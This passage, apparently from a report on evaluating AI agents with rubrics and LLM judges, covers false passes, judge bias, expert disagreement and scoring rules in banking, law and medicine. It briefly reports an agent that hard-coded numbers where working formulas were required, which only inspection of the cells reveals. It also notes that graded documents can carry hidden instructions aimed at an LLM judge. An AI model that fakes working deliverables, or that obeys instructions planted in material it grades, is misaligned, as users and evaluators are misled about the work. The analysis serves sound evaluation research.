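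Converting a spreadsheet to text can also hide a serious fault. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a merger model whose results would update when a banker changed the price. The agent did the calculations in Python and wrote only fixed numbers into the spreadsheet. As text, these look the same as the results of working formulas, so a grader has to inspect the cells to notice the difference.

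Dücker and colleagues compared complete systems, including their own, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of opening the files. But they also tested RewardKit, a separately developed grader that opens files in a similar way. With three of four models, its F1 on the banking tasks was statistically indistinguishable from Gandalf's, and RewardKit cost 24% to 44% less with all four. This suggests that the approach matters more than the software.

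### Averages hide the costly errors

BankerToolBench, the source of the banking study's tasks, uses a grader called Gandalf. Lau and colleagues compared Gandalf's verdicts with bankers' settled verdicts on 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks. The two matched on 88.2% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.76. Grading cost about $0.50 per task, and repeated runs differed very little.

The grader passed 18.6% of the criteria that the deliverables hadn't met. The share was 13.2% for criteria on technical correctness and 39.6% for criteria on whether the agent had followed its instructions. Accuracy on the instruction-following criteria was still 83.5%, because the deliverables met most of them. A developer who looks only at accuracy would miss these false passes, so it is worth calculating the false-pass rate separately for each kind of criterion.

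The choice of model can affect which kind of error a grader makes more than how many it makes in total. In the later banking study, Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.8% of the unmet criteria and failed 6.8% of the met ones. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it passed only 2.7% of the unmet criteria but failed 16.3% of the met ones. The F1 scores, 0.864 and 0.849, barely reflect this difference. A clinic checking drug interactions would probably want the stricter grader, while a bank whose reviewers look at every failure by hand might prefer the more lenient one. A newer model isn't always a better judge, since GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT-6.1-Sol, reached an F1 of 0.892.

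A model can also be strict on one kind of work and lenient on another. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding runs, where it often treated optional conditions as compulsory, but more lenient on research reports, where it tended to accept partial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 showed roughly the opposite pattern. A developer therefore can't use a judge's measured leniency in one field to correct its scores in another.

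### Legal and medical verdicts

For law, *LexRubric* compares its judge, the small model Qwen3.6-27B, with three legal experts. The experts scored six models' answers to 50 questions. On average, the judge gave the same verdict as an expert on 79.4% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.589.

An agreement rate of 79.4% means that the judge and an expert will differ on roughly four of the about 19 criteria per answer. Some of that difference may come from the experts, because the figure averages three comparisons with individuals rather than using a settled verdict. The figure also doesn't separate false passes from false fails, so a law firm couldn't use it to tell how often bad advice gets through.

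The judge was better at ranking models than at judging individual criteria. It put 90% of model pairs in the same order as the experts did, because errors on individual criteria partly cancel out over many answers. The judge is therefore reliable enough for a first choice between two models, but not for deciding whether a particular memo can go to a client.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. In studies that compared LLM judges with human experts, the two often showed moderate to strong agreement, but this varied substantially between tasks. The most common judge was GPT-4o, now an old model, which was used in 34 of the studies. Most of the 54 studies on clinical decisions concerned diagnosis, screening or mental health. Only 5 were mainly about clinical safety and quality, so there is little evidence on whether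 a judge will notice a dangerous reply.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, studies one kind of dangerous reply, a confident answer to a question that lacks essential facts. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from the HealthBench benchmark and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Four models replied to every conversation. The same four models then judged all 200 replies on the single criterion of whether the reply acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked for more information.

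Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, graded 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. The shares that each grader called appropriate were:

| Grader | Appropriate replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

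All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter of the two clinicians, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. Whether a judge looks too lenient therefore depends partly on which clinician it is compared with.

The test was also crude. The 50 replies answered only 33 different messages, and the deletion had cut off 24 of those mid-word. According to Afrasyab's own check, 14 could still be answered safely and 7 were administrative or rewriting tasks, where expressing uncertainty wasn't the main concern. These flaws don't seem to explain the leniency. On the 28 replies to clinical questions that did lack important information, the gap between the judges and the majority of the three physicians was larger, at 29 percentage points instead of 21. Still, this is a small study by a single author who also took part in the grading.

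### Why several judges can be wrong together

Developers often respond to uncertain verdicts by asking several times and taking the majority. If a judge is right about a criterion with probability p each time, and the votes are independent, the majority of three votes is right with probability

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each of three independent votes is correct with probability 0.8, the majority is correct with probability 0.896, so voting helps. If each is correct with probability 0.3, the majority is correct with probability 0.216, which is worse than a single vote. Repeating the question therefore reduces random errors, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely when the judge is usually wrong on that question.

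Peng and colleagues found that taking more votes from the same model can help or hurt. For most of the six models they tested, three to five votes gave most of the gain, which was at most about 4 points on coding runs and 1 point on research reports. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.6 points lower on coding runs with nine votes than with one. It was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria, where the extra votes outvoted its occasional correct verdicts.

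Using different models should help more, provided that they make different mistakes. In Afrasyab's sample, they often made the same ones. The stricter clinician found 24 of the 50 replies inappropriate. GPT-5.5 passed 17 of these, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16, Gemini 3.5 Flash 12 and Grok 4.3 9. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of replies that all four passed would be

24 × (17/24) × (16/24) × (12/24) × (9/24) ≈ 2

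All four judges called 31 of the replies appropriate. The stricter clinician agreed on 74% of those and disagreed on the other 8. The more lenient clinician agreed on 84%, so some of the 8 are matters of opinion. But even by the lenient standard, about one in six of these unanimous verdicts was wrong.

Judges can share errors because they were trained on similar text, or because some replies look careful but aren't. The instruction itself can also mislead all of them, as when models from three vendors reproduced the false alarms in the trip-planning experiment that Rodrigues re-examined. A fourth judge with the same instruction wouldn't have helped there.

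Shared errors are less of a problem on some tasks. In RuVerBench, the cases that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 got wrong had an average overlap of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding runs. That is still more than chance would produce, since two judges that each got a random 8% of cases wrong would share only about 4% of the cases that either got wrong. But many errors are made by one judge and not another, so disagreement between judges is a useful signal that a person should check the criterion.

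The rule for combining votes also matters. In Afrasyab's sample of 50 replies, accepting a reply when at least two of the four judges called it appropriate let through 16 replies that the stricter clinician rejected and wrongly failed 1 good reply. Requiring all four to agree let through 8 and wrongly failed 3. Grok 4.3 alone did almost as well with a quarter of the calls, letting through 9 and wrongly failing 2. With so few replies, these differences are suggestive at best, but they make it doubtful that a larger panel of models is automatically more valid.

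### Favouritism, length and hidden instructions

A judge may favour answers from its own model family. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the judges from the other three companies rated 30% of them overconfident on average. GPT-5.5 ranked second-safest of the four models when it was the only judge, but third when all four judges were used.

Part of that gap arises because GPT-5.5 judged all models' replies leniently. After subtracting this leniency, Afrasyab estimated that it still passed its own replies about 11 percentage points more often than expected. The association between judge and company was statistically significant across all four companies (p = 0.04), but not for GPT-5.5 alone. The study had only one model per company, so it couldn't determine whether judges favored their own company's models or a familiar style. Either would be a reason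 not to use an agent's own model as its only judge.

Li and colleagues list several other biases found in LLM judges, including a preference for longer answers and for fluent but weak reasoning. Judging one criterion at a time should reduce these biases, because the judge looks for a particular statement instead of forming a general impression, but it doesn't remove them. A 40-page report on change-of-control clauses contains many more passages that nearly meet a criterion than a 4-page one, and judges are known to accept near-matches. A developer can test for this by adding correct but irrelevant paragraphs to a report and checking that no verdict changes.

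A graded document can also contain text that reads as an instruction to the judge. This text could come from the agent, or from a source document that the agent quoted in good faith. The judge receives the developer's rules and the document in the same request and may not keep them apart. Peng and colleagues told their human annotators to treat everything in the agent's output as data and never to follow instructions in it. Their published prompts for the LLM judges contain no such warning, and neither does the prompt in *LexRubric*.

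A grader that can open files and run code is riskier, since it could do more harm than returning a wrong verdict. Gandalf therefore works on a temporary copy of the files under a separate user account, and its tools can't change the agent's work. Text in the files could still influence its verdict.

### Safeguards for a legal judge

A law firm that wants to use an LLM judge on its memos can use several safeguards, but researchers have tested only some of them, and mostly outside law.

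*LexRubric* judges each criterion in a separate request. Peng and colleagues tested this practice by putting several criteria into one request instead. On research reports the effect was small and mixed, but on coding runs with four or five criteria per request, every model lost accuracy, several by more than 20 points. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the experiments used only a fifth of the benchmark. That sample would contain only about 29 unmet coding criteria, so a few changed verdicts can change the score a lot.

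Graders that can reopen the files seem to remain accurate with larger groups of criteria. On the banking tasks, Gandalf's F1 was 0.858 with 64 criteria per session, 0.880 with 16 and 0.870 with 4, at costs of about $10, $26 and $72. For a short memo, grading each criterion in a separate request costs little and is safer. For a large set of deal documents, groups of about 16 would be a reasonable starting point if the judge can reopen the files.

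Strict instructions are harder to recommend in general. Peng and colleagues told judges to pass a criterion only if the output met it explicitly and completely. On coding runs, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. An instruction to accept equivalent wording also helped some models and hurt others, so developers have to retest the wording whenever the model changes.

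Another plausible safeguard is a guide to professional conventions, since a judge may lack knowledge that a competent lawyer would take for granted. When Dücker and colleagues gave the grader Gandalf such a guide for banking, it became slightly stricter, but its F1 did not measurably change. They suggest the guide added little because many of the criteria already stated the expected value, and they expect a guide to matter more where the criteria leave conventions unstated.

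Several other safeguards have no direct test on legal rubrics in these studies:

- *LexRubric* asks the judge to explain each verdict. Li and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning goes with less variable scores in medicine, but *LexRubric* didn't compare verdicts with and without explanations.
- Its rules on inference, examples and negative criteria address real sources of error. The 79.4% agreement applies to the whole prompt, so nobody can tell from it which rules help.
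- Nagl's separate verdicts for "not applicable" and "uncertain" would let a judge hand difficult points to a lawyer. RuVerBench, *LexRubric* and the banking study all score a simple met or not met, so they can't show whether a judge would use the extra verdicts well.
- A warning to treat the memo as data is cheap to add, but none of the three tested judges against hidden instructions.

A developer can make the judge's explanations more useful by requiring it to quote the memo for every "met" verdict on a positive criterion. Code can then check that the quotation appears in the memo, as it does for quotations from contracts. This would catch invented evidence but not a misread passage.

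Whichever safeguards the firm chooses, Peng and colleagues advise testing the judge in the setting where the firm will use it. This requires many labels because false passes can occur only on unmet criteria. If a third of the criteria are unmet, as in the banking study, lawyers have to label about 150 to get 50 unmet ones. If the judge wrongly passes 5 of those 50, its true rate of false passes could plausibly be between 4% and 21%.

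## How far experts agree, and how to use a panel

The lawyers who label those 150 criteria won't always agree. If two of them would give different verdicts on the same criterion, the judge's measured error rate depends partly on which lawyer labelled it. With a panel, the developer can see these disagreements and has a way to settle them.

As in the banking study, at least two experts grade each criterion independently, and a senior reviewer settles any differences (adjudication). Nagl reports that graders drift towards a grade they have already seen, so the experts shouldn't see each other's verdicts before giving their own. Experts who confer will agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

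Suppose the Crestview report advises the company to "seek Pinnacle's written waiver as part of the closing process", but the criterion requires the report to recommend obtaining the waiver before closing. One lawyer marks the criterion met because the report asks for a written waiver. Another marks it not met because a buyer who asks on closing day has no time to renegotiate if Pinnacle refuses. The senior reviewer compares both reasons with the wording of the criterion and would probably choose "not met".

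The reviewer needs the reasons because an expert can fail a memo for something the rubric never required. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on scientific work, guards against this by having a person step in when a language model's output contradicts a verdict given by code. The person checks the reason given in the output against the rubric and the recorded evidence, and keeps the ruling in a ledger. A law firm could keep a similar ledger, since the same dispute about closing dates will probably recur in the next deal.

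With three experts, the developer could skip the senior reviewer and take the majority verdict. This is cheaper, but it discards the dissenter's reason, and the dissenter may be right. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of reviews of scientific papers, reports that 83.6% of the flaws raised by human reviewers came from a single reviewer. Experts checked a subset of the flaws and marked 53 of the single-reviewer ones as valid and critical. A rule that kept only flaws raised by at least two reviewers would have lost all 53. Reviewers of papers choose which flaws to mention, whereas panel members all answer the same question, so lone objections should be rarer on a panel. Even so, a lawyer who is alone in failing a memo may have read a clause in an appendix that the others skipped.

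When experts disagree, both sides sometimes have a defensible case. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which three examiners interpreted the grading rules differently on points the rules didn't cover. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority reading, and none reproduced the defensible minority reading. A developer who kept only the majority's verdicts would not see that the judges had missed the minority reading.

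### Why physicians disagree

OpenAI's HealthBench tests language models on health conversations, using rubrics whose criteria are worth between −10 and +10 points. For 34 of the criteria, such as those on emergency referrals and asking for missing context, physicians also judged whether models' replies met them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, and exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases.

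The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians giving random verdicts at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases. The kappa is therefore only about 0.36 (1 − 0.225/0.354).

To find the source of the variation, Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and fitted the model

verdict = overall average + physician + criterion + remainder

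A physician who grades leniently has a high physician term, and a criterion that replies usually meet has a high criterion term. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% that neither term explains.

Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the reply itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad replies, on which two physicians may agree completely. Interpreting the whole remainder as noise, as they do, therefore overstates the disagreement. The split rate gives a rough estimate of how much physicians disagree about the same case. A pair of verdicts has a variance of 0.5 if they differ and zero if they match, so a split rate of 22.5% corresponds to a variance of about 0.11, or roughly three fifths of the total variance of 0.18.

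Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. When the researchers removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians split on their cases.

Missing information had a much larger effect. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

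| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

For instance, a patient might ask whether ibuprofen is safe with "my heart pills" without naming them. One physician assumes a blood thinner and fails a reply that says yes, while another assumes a cholesterol drug and passes it. When the medical evidence itself is unclear, both physicians know this and can agree that a good reply should say so.

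If supplying the missing context brought the last group's split rate down to that of the others, the overall rate would fall from about 19% to 13%. That estimate is optimistic because conversations with missing context may also be harder in other ways. Even in that group, physicians agreed on 72% of cases, and the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split.

A test writer therefore has to decide whether the test is meant to check how the agent handles the missing fact. If it isn't, the writer should add the drug's name to the patient's message. If it is, the writer should leave the message alone, because real patients leave things out. The criterion should then state what the agent has to do: "The reply asks which heart medicine the patient takes before it says whether ibuprofen is safe."

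Changing the wording of criteria may help less. Physicians split more often on criteria that called for a value judgment, but the length of the reply and the wording and length of the criterion together explained only 1.2% of the variation. Nor can a language model be relied on to repair the wording alone. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) identified the clauses on which LLM judges disagreed and clarified them without asking any experts. On a set of text summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other but no more with expert ratings, and on HealthBench the method had no measurable effect. The developer should ask the physicians why they differed before rewriting any criteria.

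Much of the disagreement will remain. Physicians mostly agree on clearly good and clearly bad replies, and split on borderline ones. Some might also grade the same reply differently a second time. HealthBench has no data on this because no physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of borderline breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

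### Lawyers and compliance reviewers

Researchers have measured disagreement among law graders since the 1960s. For *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, Klein and Hart (1968) sent the same 80 contract law exam answers to professors at 16 US law schools, who graded them on a five-point scale. Nagl gives the number of professors as 17. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, was .58 for a single professor's grade and .96 for the average of all the professors' grades.

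The second figure follows from the first. If each grader has reliability r and the graders' errors are independent, the average of k graders has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = .58 and k = 17, this gives .96. Two graders would reach .73, three .81 and five .87, so most of the gain comes from the first few extra graders.

A reliable average grade can still reflect something other than legal quality. The professors' average grade correlated at .56 with the length of the answer. Longer answers may cover more legal issues, but the average grade from two people with no legal training also correlated at .63 with the professors' average. Both groups may have responded partly to features that have little to do with law.

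German graders also differ a lot. In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("Every marking a different grade"), Hufeld had 23 people grade 15 beginners' exams, and each exam received 15 or 16 grades. The graders had a model solution but no list of points. On the 18-point German scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average. This figure exaggerates how much two graders would typically differ, because the range tends to grow with the number of graders. Hufeld also estimates that only 42% of grades fall within one point of an exam's average. If the grades follow a bell curve, both figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and two graders picked at random would differ by about 2 points on average.

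Graders differ less when they use a point scheme. *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of graders on a mock exam in public law. According to Nagl's summary, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one.

Experts can disagree even when the criteria are detailed. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,100 legal and financial tasks, with rubrics written by professionals. When an independent expert reviewed the finished criteria, the experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of them. But when two experts graded the same answers on 101 tasks, their kappa was only 0.589. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because only kappa corrects for chance agreement, and a reviewer who sees a finished criterion may be inclined to accept it. Still, a team that has approved a rubric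 shouldn't assume its members will apply it the same way.

Compliance work has similar problems. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Each excerpt was meant to show that a system complied with one article of the EU's AI Act. Six law students, law graduates and lawyers did the reviewing, with three of them scoring each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651. Alpha resembles kappa but works for more than two graders and can count a difference of four points as worse than a difference of one:

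α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Marino and colleagues call an alpha of 0.651 moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two reviewers, one who scored about 0.9 points too low on average and another who scored about 0.6 points too high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The researchers kept both in the data, which was sensible because a strict reviewer may be the one who knows the law best.

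Differences in strictness between reviewers mattered more here than in HealthBench, perhaps because this panel had only 6 reviewers instead of 186 and used a five-point scale. Most developers will also have a small panel, so they should compare the reviewers' average scores before relying on them.

The three reviewers disagreed most about a credit-scoring system, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The benchmark uses the median, 5, as its reference. Anyone who saw only that number would think the documentation almost certainly complied, although one reviewer thought compliance very unlikely.

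Explicit grading rules seem to improve agreement. Among the three examiners in the Thai study, alpha was .36 overall but .75 where the rule was explicit. An internal compliance team could get a similar benefit by writing down how it interprets a vague legal requirement before anyone starts grading.

### Comparing two memos instead of scoring each

If lawyers disagree about scores, perhaps they should just pick the better of two memos. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* on 30 of Harvey's legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. The 51 participating lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience.

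The researchers needed answers whose order of quality they knew, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write each answer at one of three levels (excellent, good or intermediate). The prompt set the same level for six qualities: depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer at each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

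To turn the comparisons into a ranking, Yang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each quality level a strength, chosen to fit the observed choices as well as possible. If two levels have strengths a and b, the probability that a lawyer prefers the one with strength a is

P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

A difference of 0.7 in strength, for example, means that lawyers choose the stronger level about 67% of the time.

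| | Comparing pairs | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Ordering the levels at random would give an average correlation of 0, so the rubric scores did little better than chance. But the 0.908 for comparing pairs comes from pooling many lawyers' choices. A single comparison matched the intended order only about two thirds of the time, so one lawyer's preference between two memos is weak evidence.

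More rubric scoring wouldn't necessarily have helped, because answers at different levels received the same number of points about three quarters of the time when compared on individual criteria that award points. For instance, an intermediate memo and an excellent one can both mention the notice period, even if only the excellent memo explains what follows from it. The rubrics were also fairly short, with 13 criteria on average and only 2 for one of the tasks. The much longer rubrics for Harvey's newer agent tasks might distinguish the levels better.

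The intended order is also open to doubt, because it rests on an instruction to a model and nobody independently established that each "excellent" answer was better. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic, but GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 cases. The six qualities also varied together, which they don't in most real memos. When GPT-5.4 graded answers with mixed qualities, comparing pairs had a similar advantage, but no lawyers repeated that test.

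Length is a more serious problem. The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the weaker answer in 300 pairs with a new one that was longer than the excellent answer, and had 12 of the lawyers repeat the comparisons. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The researchers estimated the effect of length by assuming that it helped the excellent answer before the change exactly as much as it hurt afterwards. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, then

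50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about 66% of the original advantage over guessing was associated with length. Some of that may reflect real quality, since longer answers can contain more useful analysis, and the new answers may have improved as they got longer. But we can't tell from this how much the lawyers were rewarding legal skill. The advantage of comparing pairs was smallest among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience, who matched the intended order 55.7% of the time when comparing pairs and 50.6% when using rubrics.

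Even a perfect ranking isn't enough to decide whether a memo can go to a client, because it has no pass mark. It also doesn't show what the developer needs to repair.

Comparisons can, however, reveal gaps in a rubric. If several lawyers prefer a memo with a lower rubric score, the developer should ask them why. The rubric may be missing a criterion, such as whether the memo commits to a recommendation, or the lawyers may just have liked the longer memo.

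### A protocol for a panel

A panel is too expensive to grade everything an agent writes. Its main use is to produce reference verdicts for testing a judge, and it can also check some real deliverables. The following procedure draws on the findings above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Choose what needs two experts.** For reference verdicts, two experts should grade every criterion in the sample. For real deliverables, they are worth the cost where a false pass could do serious harm, as with a drug interaction, and where a criterion needs professional judgment, as with a risk rating. One expert is enough for a criterion that states the expected fact, if code can't check it. A second expert should also grade a random tenth of these, because disagreement is hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to do so from features such as length and wording, and did only slightly better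 than chance.

2. **Grade independently.** The experts first practise on an old deliverable and discuss their differences. They then work alone, without seeing the LLM judge's verdict, and record a verdict, the passage it rests on and a reason. Nagl notes that major exams also mix in scripts with known scores to detect graders who become stricter or more lenient over time.

3. **Find out why they differ.** If one expert overlooked a passage, that expert corrects the verdict. If the case lacks a fact or the criterion has two meanings, the developer repairs the test and both experts grade the item again. Only the remaining differences need adjudication. The senior reviewer should reach a verdict alone before reading the experts' reasons, and then write a ruling that refers to the criterion.

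4. **Record "experts differ" when both verdicts are defensible.** Suppose the facts are complete and the criterion is clear, but two clinicians still disagree about whether a reply to a patient with mild symptoms is urgent enough. If the senior reviewer finds both views medically sound, a forced verdict would hide a real difference of opinion. The label isn't appropriate if one expert made a mistake or the clinic has a policy that settles the question. And it doesn't make the reply safe to send, so somebody responsible for the patient still has to decide.

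*RAR^2* (2026), which tests a way of training models with rubrics, already allows for outcomes like this. A third expert settles disagreements, and the final label can be "Drop" instead of a verdict. When testing an LLM judge, the developer should leave items on which experts differ out of the false-pass and false-fail rates and report their number separately. Otherwise, the judge is marked wrong when it agrees with a competent minority. Nagl cites a study in which judges selected using forced single labels performed up to 31% worse. The developer should still keep each expert's vote and reasons, since a new policy or court decision may later settle the matter.

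The cost depends mostly on who grades. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer took about 4.7 minutes to grade a rubric averaging 13 criteria, or roughly 22 seconds per criterion. At that speed, two lawyers grading the same 150 criteria would spend about 108 minutes between them. If they disagreed as often as the physicians did, 34 criteria would need further attention, adding about 100 minutes at an assumed three minutes each. Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at $125 an hour if they were recruited through a data company and $1,000 if they worked at large firms, so the three and a half hours would cost about $440 or $3,500. This is probably too low for the Crestview report, because each lawyer would first have to read the 19 source documents.

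## Combining many verdicts into one test result

A developer may have 60 verdicts on a single memo and still not know whether it passes. Most test suites combine the verdicts using one of three rules, and the same memo can pass under one rule and fail under another.

### Three rules

Let vᵢ be 1 if the deliverable meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be the weight of that criterion. A weighted sum gives the share of the points that the deliverable earns:

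S = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The deliverable passes if S reaches a threshold the developer set in advance. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into tests, uses this rule with a separate threshold for each task.

All-pass grading ignores the weights and multiplies the verdicts:

A = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

A single 0 makes the product 0, so the deliverable passes only if it meets every criterion.

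A must-pass rule multiplies only the verdicts on a few critical criteria. If G is that product, the score is

M = G × S

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, scores agents this way.

Suppose the rubric for the memo on the tenant's lease has six criteria, and the memo meets all of them except the one about the deposit:

| The memo… | Points | Must-pass? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives 30 June as the earliest exit date | 6 | Yes | Met |
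| says that notice must be in writing | 4 | Yes | Met |
| cites the clause on notice | 4 | No | Met |
| states the rent due until the exit date | 3 | No | Met |
| says when the landlord must return the deposit | 2 | No | Not met |
| fits on one page | 1 | No | Met |

The memo's weighted sum is 18/20, or 90%, so it passes if the threshold is 75%. It fails under all-pass grading. Its must-pass score is 1 × 90% = 90%.

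Now suppose the memo covers the deposit but doesn't say that notice must be in writing. The weighted sum is 80%, which still passes, although a tenant who relies on the memo might give notice by phone and remain bound by the lease. All-pass grading fails both this memo and the first one. Only the must-pass rule passes the first memo and fails this one, with scores of 90% and 0.

With a weighted sum, good work on ordinary points can make up for a fatal mistake. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 professional tasks in which the obvious approach is wrong. In one, a buyer gives a company 48 hours to accept an offer that comes with 60 days of exclusivity. Models calculated what the company was worth, but missed that the time pressure suggests the buyer expects a bargain. An output that fails any core criterion scores zero, and the best model met all the core criteria on only 27.9%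 of tasks. The outputs that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, so a weighted sum would have given them substantial credit.

Nagl describes a more extreme case from a Polish exam for judges of procurement disputes. An LLM judge with the official criteria and model solution gave three machine-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends that examiners define such errors in advance. Nobody has tested whether this would have helped the LLM judge here, and a must-pass list can only include errors that somebody anticipated.

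Grupen and colleagues chose all-pass grading for Harvey's legal benchmark because a report that finds eight of ten risks isn't "80% useful" if the two it misses could change the economics of the deal or surface after it closes. This argument is convincing if every criterion is necessary, but some omissions are minor. For example, a partner could add a missing line about a deposit in a minute.

All-pass grading also gives little information about weaker agents. On the coding benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), four models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, so a pass rate would hardly separate them. The benchmark instead combines weighted criteria with two kinds of must-pass rule. Failing a "gate", such as the rule against changing the project's existing tests, sets the score to zero, while failing a "blocker" only caps it.

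With a weighted sum, the developer also has to choose a threshold. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, passes a task if it scores at least 85% and no component of the rubric scores below 3. Thresholds between 75% and 90% ranked the agents in nearly the same order, but the ranking was less stable at 95%, where only 7% of runs passed. Removing the minimum for each component let only five more runs pass. That is unlikely to change the ranking much, but one of those five could still be the memo that leaves out the written notice.

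A short must-pass list is usually the best way to decide whether a document can go to a client, and the score on the other criteria then indicates how much editing remains. A weighted sum is more useful for comparing two versions of an agent. All-pass grading suits a rubric that contains only necessary criteria. With any of these rules, code should do the arithmetic because, as Nagl notes, models sometimes add up points wrongly.

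### The Harvey benchmark under all-pass grading

The testing company Vals AI ran 44 models on 120 of Harvey's private tasks. Its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, reports that the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks. Two LLM judges graded every task, and the final score is the average of their two pass rates.

Harvey's public tasks average about 60 criteria. If the private ones are similar and each criterion had an independent 96.3% chance of success, the agent would pass

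0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 10%

of tasks. It passed almost three times as many, so its failures probably cluster in certain tasks. At 96.3%, a task with 60 criteria has 2.2 failures on average. If 27% of tasks have none, the others average about three.

Clustering is expected when the rubric splits each legal issue into four to nine criteria, because an agent that overlooks one clause can fail several criteria at once. But part of the gap may come from differences in rubric length. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 90, independent failures would give a pass rate of 18%.

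In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported a similar gap in an earlier run. Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, met 93.6% of criteria but passed 14.2% of tasks. If each task had 60 criteria and the model met each one independently at that rate, it would have passed about 2% of tasks.

Artificial Analysis has since added a must-pass condition to all-pass grading. Under its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a task scores zero if the deliverable contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented or false statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. A rubric can easily miss such a statement if nobody expected it, because it lists what the deliverable should contain. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but scored 8.9%, with an average of 1.68 material hallucinations per task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% but scored 15.0% because it averaged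 0.06 per task.

Small differences between the scores mean little. In the Vals results, Muse Ember came second with 25.0%. Two judges each ruled on whether 120 tasks passed, and the leader was ahead by only 5 of those 240 verdicts. Muse Ember cost $0.12 per task and Gemini 4 Argon $10.55, so a law firm would have reason to try Muse Ember first.

Vals also reports that Harvey repaired the benchmark by removing 17 criteria that no agent could have met and replacing a source document that didn't match its task. Under all-pass grading, one impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible, so these 17 could have made up to 14% of the tasks impossible to pass. Each would have lowered the maximum score on a typical task by about a sixtieth if the grade were a weighted sum.

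Vals also fixed how its judges see redlines, which are contracts with proposed insertions and deletions marked. The software that read the agents' Word files didn't preserve these tracked changes, so the judges couldn't see the edits they had to grade. They can now see both the tracked changes and the comments in the margin. Vals then reran every model, and the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

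### How grader errors add up

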